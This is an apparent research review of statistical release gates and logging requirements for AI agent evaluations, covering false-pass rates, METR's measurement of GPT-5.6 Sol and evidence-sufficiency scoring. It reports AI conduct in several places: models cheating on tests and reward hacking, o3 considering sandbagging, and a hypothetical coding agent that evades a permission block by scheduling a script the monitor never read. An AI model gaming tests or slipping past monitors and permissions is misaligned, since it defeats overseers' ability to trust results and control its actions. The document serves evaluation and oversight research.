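A false pass occurs when a gate lets through a system whose true failure rate is at or above the limit, and a false block occurs when it stops a system whose rate is below the limit. The table gives the chances of both errors for a gate that opens only after 299 trials without a failure and is meant to keep out any system that fails at least 1% of the time.

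| True failure rate | Gate opens | Gate stays shut | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 99.8% | False pass |
| 1% | 5% | 95% | False pass |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% | False block |
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | False block |
| 0.01% | 97% | 3% | False block |

The gate is good at keeping bad systems out, but it also often rejects good ones. A system whose failure rate is a tenth of the permitted maximum still fails the gate about a quarter of the time, because one failure in 299 tests is enough to stop it. Failing the gate once therefore does not show that a system is bad.

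The company can reduce false blocks without lowering the standard by running a longer test that tolerates a few failures. It could run 473 trials and allow one failure, or 628 and allow two. Either rule keeps the chance of a false pass at 5% or less. For the system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of a false block falls from 26% to 8% with the first rule and to below 3% with the second.

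The company has to choose the rule before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one failure, extends the test to 473, sees another and extends it to 628. Each rule alone would give a system that fails 1% of the time a 5% chance of passing, but applying them in sequence gives it three chances and raises the total to more than 9%. Testing many candidates has a similar effect. If the company puts 20 versions of the agent through the 299-trial test and each fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

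Developers do look at results as they come in, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound that allows for this. Because a developer can fix the failures it has seen, the bound is on the chance that the next session produces a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Statisticians have long estimated such chances with the Good–Turing method, which estimates the probability of a new type as the share of observations whose type has appeared only once. If 1,000 sessions turned up six kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimate would be 0.6%.

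That estimate suits a test of fixed length. Li and colleagues replace it with an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure, which holds at every point in the test simultaneously with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The method is like betting, session after session, against the claim that this chance is still above some level. Each session without a new kind of failure adds to the winnings. If the claim were true, the winnings would be unlikely ever to grow large, so large winnings justify rejecting it. The developer can therefore check after each session and stop as soon as the bound falls below the required limit. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks. The basic guarantee requires test tasks drawn from the same distribution as real use, though Li and colleagues extend it to known differences between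 the two and to imperfect automated graders.

### Repeated runs of one task

All of these counts assume independent trials. Agent evaluations often break that assumption, because testers run each task several times. If the coding agent leaves a protected file alone in one run, it will probably do so again in the next run of the same task, so the second run adds less information than a new task would. With $n$ runs in total, $m$ runs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the effective number of independent trials is

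$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 tasks, 10 runs each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 runs are worth about 182 independent trials. If all of them are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6%, when a naive count would have given 0.3%. More runs of the same tasks hardly help. At this correlation, 100 tasks can never be worth more than 200 trials, however often the company repeats them, so they can't satisfy the 299-trial gate. It would take 165 tasks with 10 runs each, or 299 tasks with one run each. (The formula describes the precision of an average, so its use with a clean record is an approximation.)

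A test without failures also leaves $\rho$ unknown, because the correlation shows only in how failures cluster. The cautious choice is to assume that runs of one task always agree and count only the tasks, which gives an upper bound of 3% for 100 tasks without failures. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) makes a similar choice in a check for false alarms. It bases its verdict on 20 physical components, none of which raised a false alarm, for an upper bound of 13.9% against a limit of 20%. Dividing the data into 54 smaller units, also with no false alarms, lowers the bound to 5.4%, but the paper reports that figure only as description.

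Evaluation awareness can also link trials across different tasks. Kaur points out that if a model recognises the test and adopts one strategy throughout, the trials reveal no more than that single strategy can. Ten thousand clean runs might then show only that the model adopted a strategy of behaving well on that one occasion.

READY, Scale AI's procedure for deciding whether an organisation can rely on an agent, applies the rule about repeats. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps all runs of a case together in the analysis instead of counting them as separate cases, and requires the same for cases that share a patient, a customer or a site. The unit of counting must match the claim. For example, a company that wants to make a claim about new customers needs a sample of customers, not a thousand tasks from one customer's servers.

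### Why the bound has to meet the threshold

A gate that only compares the observed failure rate with the limit favors short tests, because the rate doesn't reflect how many trials were run. Ten clean trials and 3,000 clean trials both give an observed rate of zero, but the upper bounds on the true rate are 26% and 0.1%. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure. Its developer would then have reason to stop testing, since more trials couldn't help the agent pass and might make it fail.

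Using the bound also keeps the burden of proof on the developer. The upper bound on a failure rate must be below the limit, and the lower bound on a success rate must be above it.

In a case study by Chatrath and colleagues, 16 agent systems each answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also stated its confidence in its answers. READY accepts answers above a confidence cut-off, sends the rest to a human reviewer, and evaluates the agent and reviewer together. The researchers used 375 of the questions to choose a cut-off for each agent, then tested that fixed cut-off on the other 375. To qualify, an agent needed a 95% lower bound of at least 76% correct.

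GLM-5.2 averaged 76.2%, which would have been enough to pass, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Only 41 of its 375 test cases went to a reviewer, so nearly all of the result depended on the agent's own answers, and even perfect reviewers would not have raised the bound to 76%. Under READY's rules, a developer may not adjust the cut-off and retry the same cases. Any change requires new cases, for the same reason that the company with the coding agent may not keep extending its test.

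A developer can prepare for this by aiming above the target. Chatrath and colleagues chose their cut-offs to reach five percentage points above the target on the first half of the cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the resulting policies qualified on the second half, compared with 46% without the margin. Some of the qualifying policies are of little practical use, however. At the 76% target, Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a human.

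READY's bounds also depend on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which the study did not measure. If reviewers are right only 80% of the time, every case must go to review for 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target. The published bounds leave out chance variation in the share of cases that go to review. The method section calls for a bound that allows for this variation, but the calculation in the appendix treats the share as fixed. Each system answered each question only once, so the study did not test the rule about repeated runs.

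### Rare and severe harms

The rule of three requires an impractical number of trials for rare harms. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues used a limit of one in ten million a year for a mass-casualty event. Suppose an assistant holds a million conversations a year, any of which could lead to such an event. The chance per conversation would have to be below one in ten trillion, and a developer would need about 30 trillion trials without one to show it.

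Kaur reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should shift belief from the hypothesis that a model produces some harm at rate $p$ to the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than half once $p$ is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Tests of modest size work well for common harms. In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure at a harm rate of 1%, but at 0.01% a single failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

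A count of failures doesn't measure their severity. After 299 clean trials, the coding agent might still fail on up to 1% of tasks. If customers give it 10,000 tasks a day, that could mean up to 100 failures a day, which may be tolerable if each one misplaces a file but ruinous if each one deletes a database. READY has an optional check on the worst outcomes, but a measure based on the worst 1% of 375 cases would depend on about four of them. When there are too few such cases for a precise bound, Chatrath and colleagues want the verdict to be "insufficient evidence", without relaxing the limit.

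Better tests can provide evidence that a developer couldn't get by running more tests. Kaur calculates that if a red-team method would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to establish them for its own method, because a failed attempt provides no evidence if the method succeeds equally often against both kinds of model.

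A developer can also divide a rare harm into steps that are each common enough to test. For the coding agent, serious damage requires it to attempt an unauthorised change, get that change past the safeguards, and leave engineers unable to undo it. If the company shows that the first step happens in less than 1% of cases, the second in less than 2% of the cases that reach it, and the third in less than 5% of the cases that reach it, the combined rate is below 1 in 100,000. That takes 299, 149 and 59 clean trials, or 507 in all, compared with about 300,000 for a direct test. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can have only 85% confidence that all three hold.

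The multiplication is also valid only if the provoked changes in the second test resemble the ones the agent would attempt on its own. If the agent hides most of its rare spontaneous attempts inside permitted scripts, which the monitor in the earlier example never read, the safeguards will stop far fewer of them than the tests suggest, and the true rate could be many times higher than 1 in 100,000.

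## What raw and instrumented records keep, and what they cost

To count clean trials, somebody has to decide which trials were clean, usually from the harness's record alone. Harnesses differ greatly in how much they save. Saving more takes money and time, and some ways of doing it change how the agent behaves.

### One run through two pipelines

Suppose the company asks its coding agent to repair a login page, and the quickest repair is to edit a protected settings file. The agent tries to write to the file and gets "access denied". It tries a second command, and the connection times out. It then puts the change in a script, saves the script in a folder it is allowed to edit, and schedules it to run overnight. A grading program checks the settings file five minutes later, finds it unchanged and marks the run "no damage".

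Two pipelines record this run. The raw pipeline keeps the agent's messages, its commands, the replies it received and the final mark. The instrumented pipeline also keeps five other kinds of information, each of which lets readers answer a question they couldn't answer from the raw record.

| Addition | Content for this run | Question a reviewer can now answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | A fingerprint computed from the model's files, where the raw trace has only a product name | Is this the model the company is about to release? |
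| Permissions | The rule that refused the first write, and the account the agent was using | Did the permission system refuse the write, or had another program locked the file? |
| Scorer identity | The grading program's version, and a list of what it inspected and when | What exactly did "no damage" cover? |
| Monitor scores | 0.9 for the first command, 0.8 for the second and 0.1 for the script | Did the monitor notice the script? |
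| Errors and retries | A server crash during the second command, followed by an automatic restart | Did a safeguard stop the second write, or did the test break down? |

The instrumented record shows that the permission system stopped one write, a crash stopped another, and nothing stopped the script. A reviewer with only the raw record could still find the script by reading the commands, but might think the safeguards stopped both writes.

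Solozobov built a similar pair from one billing conversation that ended in success in both versions. The instrumented version adds the model's exact fingerprint, a list identifying the scorer, a named monitor and recorded scores. These additions raised its evidence score from 0.542 to 0.667, enough to pass a gate that blocked the raw version. The instrumented version still lacks what a reviewer would need to rerun the decision under different conditions, such as with the monitor switched off. Both versions are synthetic, but the three real traces in the same study had some of the same gaps. Each named a model without specifying its exact version, and the two public ones had no evidence about errors or retries.

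An added field helps only if a reviewer can connect it to the right event. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 saved runs of agents doing simulated banking tasks. Before each action, the agents had cited their sources with short labels such as "in-3". Two language models then read the records and had to identify, among other things, the earlier document an agent had cited for a value such as an account number. In 28 cases, this was possible only with a table linking the labels to the documents. When the researchers withheld the table, one of the models, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of the 28. Twenty-two of those answers were correct, but a reviewer could not have told from the record which ones. Both models gave better-supported answers when they had the table.

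### What reading the runs reveals

Most agent benchmarks report only whether the agent passed or failed each task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores leave three inferences unchecked: that the score reflects the agent's ability, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that a capable agent is safe to deploy. They recommend log analysis, the systematic study of everything an agent received, did and produced during a test. Their examples come from hundreds of public logs and from evaluation organisations' published reports.

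Scores can overstate or understate ability. Web-browsing agents have found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers, and coding agents have searched a codebase's later history for the fix to a bug they were asked to solve. But a scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks, led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and researchers at Transluce raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. In many evaluations, tool-use errors account for at least half of failed tasks.

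An accurate score may still be a poor guide to real work. The software's maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark. In one set of cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as their allowance grew to 50 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), so a test with a small allowance understates what an attacker willing to use more tokens could achieve.

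The threat to safety evaluation is the most relevant to a release gate. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the codebase. OpenAI's o3 reasoned about underperforming on a test of its abilities and then answered honestly, so its final answer was the same as that of a model whose reasoning never raised the option.

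Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the method on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles simulated customers under a written company policy. They ran 13 models and counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. From the logs, they found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents had passed only about 1.6% of them.

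The correction was upward partly because of how the researchers searched. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and their instructions for the automated readers covered only failed runs. They were therefore looking for unfairly hard tasks, and would have missed a task that agents could pass without doing the work.

They also found that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into violating the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had roughly equal overall scores. The customer presses the agent to break the policy in 13 of the 25 sound tasks.

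Someone has to read the records, and language models do so imperfectly. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as flawed, and the researchers' own check confirmed 23 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which they confirmed 24. Both models missed very few flawed tasks, but relying on GPT-5 alone would have meant discarding 12 sound ones. Human readers also disagree. A separate manual review by Amazon AGI reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks.

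These error rates bear on an objection that Kirgis and colleagues raise in the paper, that using models as judges reintroduces the unreliability of the original test and adds expense. They answer that looking for one stated behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They add that a judge reads the transcript only a few times, so reading a few logs closely can be worth more than paying for additional runs. Their figures support using model judges for a first pass, provided that people check what the models flag. Critics also say that testers should build better benchmarks instead, but Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

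What a record must contain depends on why someone is reading it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) separates questions about the agent from the question of whether the evaluation worked as intended. To illustrate the second, it uses a run of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and begins by describing the whole setup. The agents knew that they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but nobody had explicitly told them that this was an evaluation. A reviewer worried about evaluation awareness needs that fact, which a table of scores would not include.

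### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, reported an attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means how long a human would need for the task, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

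METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model's interim submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs.

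| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

Each way of handling a cheating run introduces a bias. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work when it may only have found the answer. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends from less than two working days to more than five working years.

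Suppose a developer set a capability threshold at a horizon of 48 hours and required the upper end of the interval to stay below it. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet this requirement if cheating runs counted as failures. If the developer discarded those runs instead, the upper end would be more than 200 times the threshold.

A harness that saved only automatic scores would have recorded each successful cheat as an ordinary pass, and METR could not have calculated the two lower figures. A yes-or-no label for each run would have made the calculation possible, but outsiders could not have checked the labels. To do that, they need the model's commands and the exact task instructions, because METR's definition of cheating depends partly on what each task forbids. The labels also cover only the cheating that METR detected, so if it missed some, even 11.3 hours is too high by METR's own standard.

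METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model falls short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions. The time horizon adds little support to METR's conclusion about the "Critical" level, which rests mainly on evidence that METR did not produce.

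### The value of an unlabelled trace

Raw traces take little extra work to collect, because the system produces them anyway and nobody has to decide beforehand which details matter. In the login example, neither pipeline had a field for "scheduled a script", but a reviewer finds the script by reading the commands. Anthropic found its models' break-ins the same way, by reviewing old transcripts.

Researchers can also use old traces to answer questions that nobody had when the tests ran. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) reanalysed 456 published runs in which agents handled telephone customers. The benchmark had failed 231 of them. Huang added a program that checks each run against the company's written rules, which raised the number of flagged runs to 391, including 160 of the 225 that the benchmark had passed. In one of those 160 runs, the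 agent reads that the contract for a phone line has ended and restores the line anyway. Two further methods, one that checks whether the agent's reasons still held and one that looks for early signs of failure, brought the total to 407.

A flag is a reason to look more closely, not proof of a failure. The early-warning method learned from the benchmark's verdicts, so its agreement with them does not confirm them. The 49 unflagged runs are not necessarily sound either, since they passed only the checks that Huang applied. Still, the analysis required no new trials, because the benchmark's developers had published complete traces instead of a table of passes and fails.

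More analysis can't supply a fact that the trace lacks. *ClaimReceipt*'s definition of sufficiency implies this, and Huang proves it. A checker can establish from the telephone runs whether an agent restored a line after reading that its contract had ended. But the published runs don't contain the full state of the company's systems, so they may not show whether the contract had actually ended.

An instrumented record normally includes the raw trace, so a developer can keep both. But a developer short of storage might keep the labels and delete the traces. The labels cover only what their designer thought to label, and nobody could reclassify METR's cheating runs from labels alone.

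### What agents' records usually lack

Existing records of agents at work often lack the detail an investigation needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. To reach a verdict, the company must answer five questions, each corresponding to what the paper calls a dimension of auditability.

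1. Action recoverability concerns what happened. A log may contain the fact that the agent queried the customer database, but omit the query and the data that came back.
2. Lifecycle coverage concerns the context. The agent may have tried to send a different email first, met a refusal, changed the wording and obtained a person's approval on the second try. Without these steps, an auditor can't tell a clean action from an attempt to get around the policy.
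3. Policy checkability concerns whether the action complied with the rules, and whether anyone can decide this from the record.
4. Responsibility attribution concerns who caused the action. If one agent passes the task to another, which then picks an outside tool, the log often identifies only the last link in the chain.
5. Evidence integrity concerns whether anyone could have altered the record unnoticed.

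Nian and colleagues report that records usually omit or barely represent errors, retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents, and that few are protected against silent changes. Of the approaches they surveyed, only two included any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, and none covered all five dimensions. The survey covers what tools and research proposals provide, not how often companies' logs fall short. The paper's largest count is 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects. They argue that insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect.

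The paper shows that one missing field can make it impossible to check whether an agent obeyed a rule, however many events the log contains. Checking a rule such as "sending an email requires prior approval" has three possible findings: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the logging format has no field for approvals, the finding is always the last one. Before testing starts, the company with the coding agent can list the rules it wants the agent to obey, note which facts would show whether it obeyed each one, and check that its harness saves them.

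### The costs of added instrumentation

Text is cheap to store. A trace of a million tokens takes up roughly four megabytes, so 300 of them would fit on a phone. Reading the traces costs more, particularly if a leading model has to go through each one several times while people refine its instructions. Snapshots of a server's entire state after every step would take far more space than the text.

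Recording an agent's tool calls need not add much delay. Nian and colleagues describe tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each call, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay would not be noticeable.

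False alarms are a bigger drawback. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in testing but also raised a false alarm on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If these errors occur independently, an agent that makes 50 harmless calls in a task has a 45% chance of triggering at least one. A human then has to step in or the agent has to find another route, so the run no longer tests the agent by itself.

An instrument may change the behaviour it records even if it can't block anything. To record reasons and citations, Yun and colleagues asked the agents to write them down before each action. They point out that even their plainest records, which omit the explanations, come from agents that had to explain themselves. METR believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of its tasks can influence how often a model cheats. The company could measure the effect by running the same tasks with and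 without the instruments. If the agent behaves differently, the instrumented runs support a release only if it keeps the same instruments.

More detailed records can also make a system look worse. If one harness logs every automatic retry and another logs only the final result, the same agent will appear more error-prone in the first. Kirgis and colleagues call for a shared logging format, which would help, but current tools vary so much that a standard is some way off. Until then, comparisons are safest within one harness, as in METR's statement about cheating rates.

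Privacy limits what a developer can keep. A test on a copied server with invented customers raises few problems, but records from real customers' systems contain personal data, passwords and trade secrets. Publishing logs can also expose a benchmark's answers to future models. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for companies that deploy agents, recommends collecting only what the purpose requires, with access controls and fixed retention periods. It does not require companies to keep a model's hidden reasoning. Leaving it out is reasonable for a bank's routine records but would be a serious loss in a safety evaluation, since the only sign that o3 had considered underperforming was in its reasoning.

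Cuneo and colleagues also distinguish an agent's account of its action from the authoritative record of what the system executed, and an attempted action from a completed one. If the only record is the agent's own, a reviewer has to trust the system it is reviewing.

Someone might also alter the record after the test. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that allows additions but no deletions, a chain in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, and digital signatures that outsiders can verify. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or true. The same paper notes that TRACE, a draft standard for signed records of agent runs, binds together the model's identity, the policy in force and a fingerprint of the tool transcript.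 It doesn't connect the run to the software release that came out of it, so a reviewer would need other evidence for that link.

More data can also make a record longer without adding evidence. In an earlier part of their study, Yun and colleagues gave a reader the tool log alone, and then the log with the agent's explanation of each action. The explanations made the input 13.9% longer, but the reader's answers stayed the same in 642 of 694 runs. The table that linked labels to documents contained no new text from the documents, yet it settled a question that the explanations had left open.

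### Evidence that nobody can recover afterwards

A developer can repeat a test with better logging, but it can't repeat a year of real use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to show what records of real use can leave out. American regulators collect reports of crashes, and California has collected reports of disengagements, in which testing of the automated system is interrupted. Both help spot problems, but neither was meant for ranking companies. Crash reports don't include the distance driven, so a company with more crashes may simply drive more. Companies also choose their own routes, vehicles and conditions.

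The missing figure is exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. One analysis of Waymo's cars could compare their crash rates with those of human drivers because the company knew its cars had driven 7.14 million miles with only passengers on board. Outsiders working from public crash reports did not have that figure. Lin and colleagues warn that information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover after deployment if nobody collected it from the start.

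The coding agent could present the same difficulty. Suppose that after release, its permission system logs every refused write but nothing about ordinary tasks. Forty refusals in a month could come from 2,000 tasks, a rate of 2%, or from 200,000, a rate of 0.02%. No later study of those 40 refusals can determine which rate is right. A count of all tasks would have determined it and taken almost no space to store.

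Methods for repairing thin records also need preparation. Nian and colleagues tested a technique that works out which of several agents wrote each part of a joint text after the logs have disappeared. It attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens correctly in teams of four to six agents. With every agent identifier removed, it identified agents with only 21.5% to 24.5% accuracy, though rival methods reached at most 4.2%. The technique relies on faint statistical signals added to the text while the agents write, so it cannot help a company that did not switch it on in advance. It also cannot show whether an action obeyed the rules or repair a record that somebody has altered.

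If the complete trace survives, the company can run a better grading program on it next year or have a new monitor score every command. Those scores would show how the new monitor rates the commands, but could not establish that the original monitor was running during the test. A product name won't identify the exact model once the provider has updated it, and a server's state is lost when the testers delete the server. Retries that the harness made without logging them can't be recovered either. The company should therefore prioritize logging the model's fingerprint, permission decisions, live monitor scores, errors and retries, the server's final state, and a count of every task attempted, because it can't record them later.

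## How the sufficiency of a record can be scored

A list of what to log helps the company before it runs its tests. Afterwards, somebody has to compare 300 finished records with the list, and two reviewers who do this by eye will probably disagree about how much each gap matters. Solozobov's Evidence Sufficiency Card instead counts the present and missing evidence. The paper describes a detailed design and a simpler tool, released in July 2026, that applies part of that design. All the published scores come from the tool.

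### Eight properties of a decision

The design covers one decision at a time, such as the coding agent's first attempt to write to the protected settings file. It sorts the facts a reviewer might need into eight property classes, each with a fixed list of required evidence.

| Property class | Required evidence | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The tool called, its arguments, the result or error, the resulting change of state | Whether a task or an attack succeeded |
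| Permission recoverability | The requested action, the verdict on it, the rule applied, the authority the agent acted under | What the permission system allowed or blocked |
| Monitor visibility | The kind of view the monitor had, the exact content it received, its score | What a monitor's score means |
| Policy-state visibility | The policy version, the context in force, a link between these and the time of the decision | Whether the agent complied with a policy |
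| Responsibility attribution | The agent that acted, the step where the action began, any delegation or human approval | Who or what caused an outcome |
| Counterfactual replayability | The inputs to the decision, the random seed or stated limits on randomness, an identifier for the run | Whether an outcome was robust or incidental |
| Claim sufficiency | The claim itself, the classes it depends on, the evidence present for each | Any claim in a safety case |
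| Evaluation-awareness confounding | Signs of a test in the agent's input, signs that it suspected a test or held back, its reasoning | How the agent behaves when nobody is testing it |

The score of a class is the share of its required evidence that the record contains:

$$r_p = \frac{|\text{present}(p)|}{|R_p|}$$

Here $R_p$ is the list of required items for class $p$, and $\text{present}(p)$ is the part of that list that the trace contains and links to the decision. An approval that appears in the log but isn't linked to this particular write counts as missing. Reasoning that a model's provider keeps hidden also counts as missing, but the card marks it "opaque", so the company knows that more logging on its own side would not help.

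Suppose the company wants to claim that its safeguards detected and blocked the first write. This claim depends on the first three classes in the table. The raw and instrumented records of the login repair would score roughly as follows.

| Property class | Raw record | Instrumented record |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | 3 of 4 = 0.75 | 4 of 4 = 1 |
| Permission recoverability | 1 of 4 = 0.25 | 4 of 4 = 1 |
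| Monitor visibility | 0 of 3 = 0 | 1 of 3 = 0.33 |

Unlike the raw record, the instrumented record includes the rule behind the refusal. It also contains the monitor's score of 0.9, but not the text the monitor received or the kind of access it had. Solozobov cites research that found monitors more effective when they can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. A reviewer who doesn't know what this monitor could read can't judge how reliable its score is.

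### The minimum and the average

The design offers two ways to reduce the eight scores to one number:

$$R_{\min} = \min_{p \in R} r_p \qquad\qquad R_{\text{mean}} = \sum_p w_p\, r_p$$

$R$ is the set of classes that the claim depends on. The weights $w_p$ add up to 1, and each is 1/8 unless the user chooses otherwise. Solozobov uses the minimum as the main score because a detailed record of actions can't compensate for a missing permission verdict. He would never report the average without the eight separate scores. For the claim about the first write, the minimum is 0 for the raw record and 0.33 for the instrumented one. The averages of the same three classes would be 0.33 and 0.78.

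An average becomes more misleading as the list gets longer. If one of twelve items is missing, the average is 11/12, or 0.917, while the minimum is 0. If the missing item is the scorer's identity, nobody can establish what "no damage" covered in any of the 300 runs. The company's count of successes is then unsupported, even though 0.917 looks like an excellent score. A developer can also raise an average by filling in whichever items are easiest to log.

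Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentStripes*, a scheme for grading AI agents, that taking the minimum score has a precedent in software engineering. The ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist for machine-learning systems, gives half a point for a test run by hand and a full point for an automated one. The final score is the lowest of four section totals, so a team can't make up for neglecting one section by doing well in the others.

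The minimum reveals a missing class but can hide a missing item within a class, because $r_p$ is an average. A permission record that has the requested action, the rule and the account but lacks the verdict scores 0.75, even though it doesn't show whether the system allowed the write. The minimum also depends on which classes the company says its claim needs. If the company leaves out monitor visibility, the instrumented login record rises from 0.33 to 1. The company should therefore name the required classes before the test, as it does with the threshold. The design also can't mark an item as inapplicable, so an agent that acted without delegation loses credit for having no delegation record.

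For two records that report the same outcome, Solozobov defines the "overclaim gap" as the difference between their minimum scores:

$$G(A,B) = |R_{\min}(A) - R_{\min}(B)|$$

For the two login records, the gap is 0.33. A gap of zero would mean only that two records are equally good or equally bad. Solozobov has not yet measured this gap on real evaluations because the released tool doesn't calculate the minimum.

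### Twelve fields and three verdicts

The released tool scores a whole trace at once and checks twelve fields. Each field scores 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing. The sufficiency score is the total divided by 12.

| Field | Evidence | Limits the verdict if incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| F01 | Objective of the evaluation and the release decision it serves | |
| F02 | Scope of the tasks and data sample | Yes |
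| F03 | Exact model, provider and version | Yes |
| F04 | Identity of the prompt, agent software and agent policy | |
| F05 | Tools, sandbox and network permissions | |
| F06 | Raw messages, events and tool calls | In one scored trace |
| F07 | Identity of the scorer and monitor | Yes |
| F08 | Retries, errors and timeouts | |
| F09 | Transcript and a way to find the run for replay | Yes |
| F10 | Notes on policy and counterfactual replay | Yes |
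| F11 | Checks for leaked answers and reward hacking | |
| F12 | Remaining uncertainty, and what the record is not sufficient for | |

(Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the testers did not intend.)

The tool then gives one of three verdicts: insufficient, conditional, or sufficient for the named decision. If the evidence on scope, model version, scorer identity or replay is missing or partial, the verdict can't rise above conditional, whatever the score, and the tool lists the fields responsible as blocking gaps. These caps restore some of the protection of a minimum, but only for the fields they cover. A trace with no evidence about permissions loses just 0.083 from its score, and the published rule doesn't cap its verdict. For the company with the coding agent, missing permissions evidence could be the most serious gap in the record.

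The company can handle this with the gate settings. The plain setting blocks a trace only if its verdict is insufficient, while the strict setting also blocks conditional verdicts. Users can also name specific fields, and the tool will block any trace in which one of them is not fully present. To match its evidence-sufficiency threshold, the company would name F03 (model version), F05 (permissions), F06 (tool calls) and F07 (scorer). The tool returns one code when it blocks a trace and another when it fails to run, so a fail-closed release process has to stop on both.

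The field for counterfactual replay creates a difficulty. The design lists six preconditions for such a replay, which reruns a recorded decision with one condition changed:

- the exact model
- the full inputs to the decision
- control over randomness, or known limits on it
- the monitor's view
- the permissions and policy in force
- enough information to rebuild the environment

The tool checks only some of these and never runs a replay. Because it relies on the developer's statement about replay, it never rates F10 above partial. A partial F10 limits the verdict to conditional, so under the published rules no trace can currently reach the top verdict, and the strict setting would block every release.

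### The raw and instrumented billing records

The tool scored the raw and instrumented versions of Solozobov's synthetic billing conversation as follows.

| | Raw | Instrumented |
|---|---|---|
| Fields present | 4 | 6 |
| Fields partial | 5 | 4 |
| Fields missing | 3 | 2 |
| Total points | 6.5 | 8 |
| Sufficiency score | 6.5/12 = 0.542 | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| Blocking gaps | F03, F07, F09, F10 | F09, F10 |

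The additions to the instrumented version complete two fields, the model version and the identity of the scorer and monitor. This adds 1.5 points, which raises the final score by 0.125.

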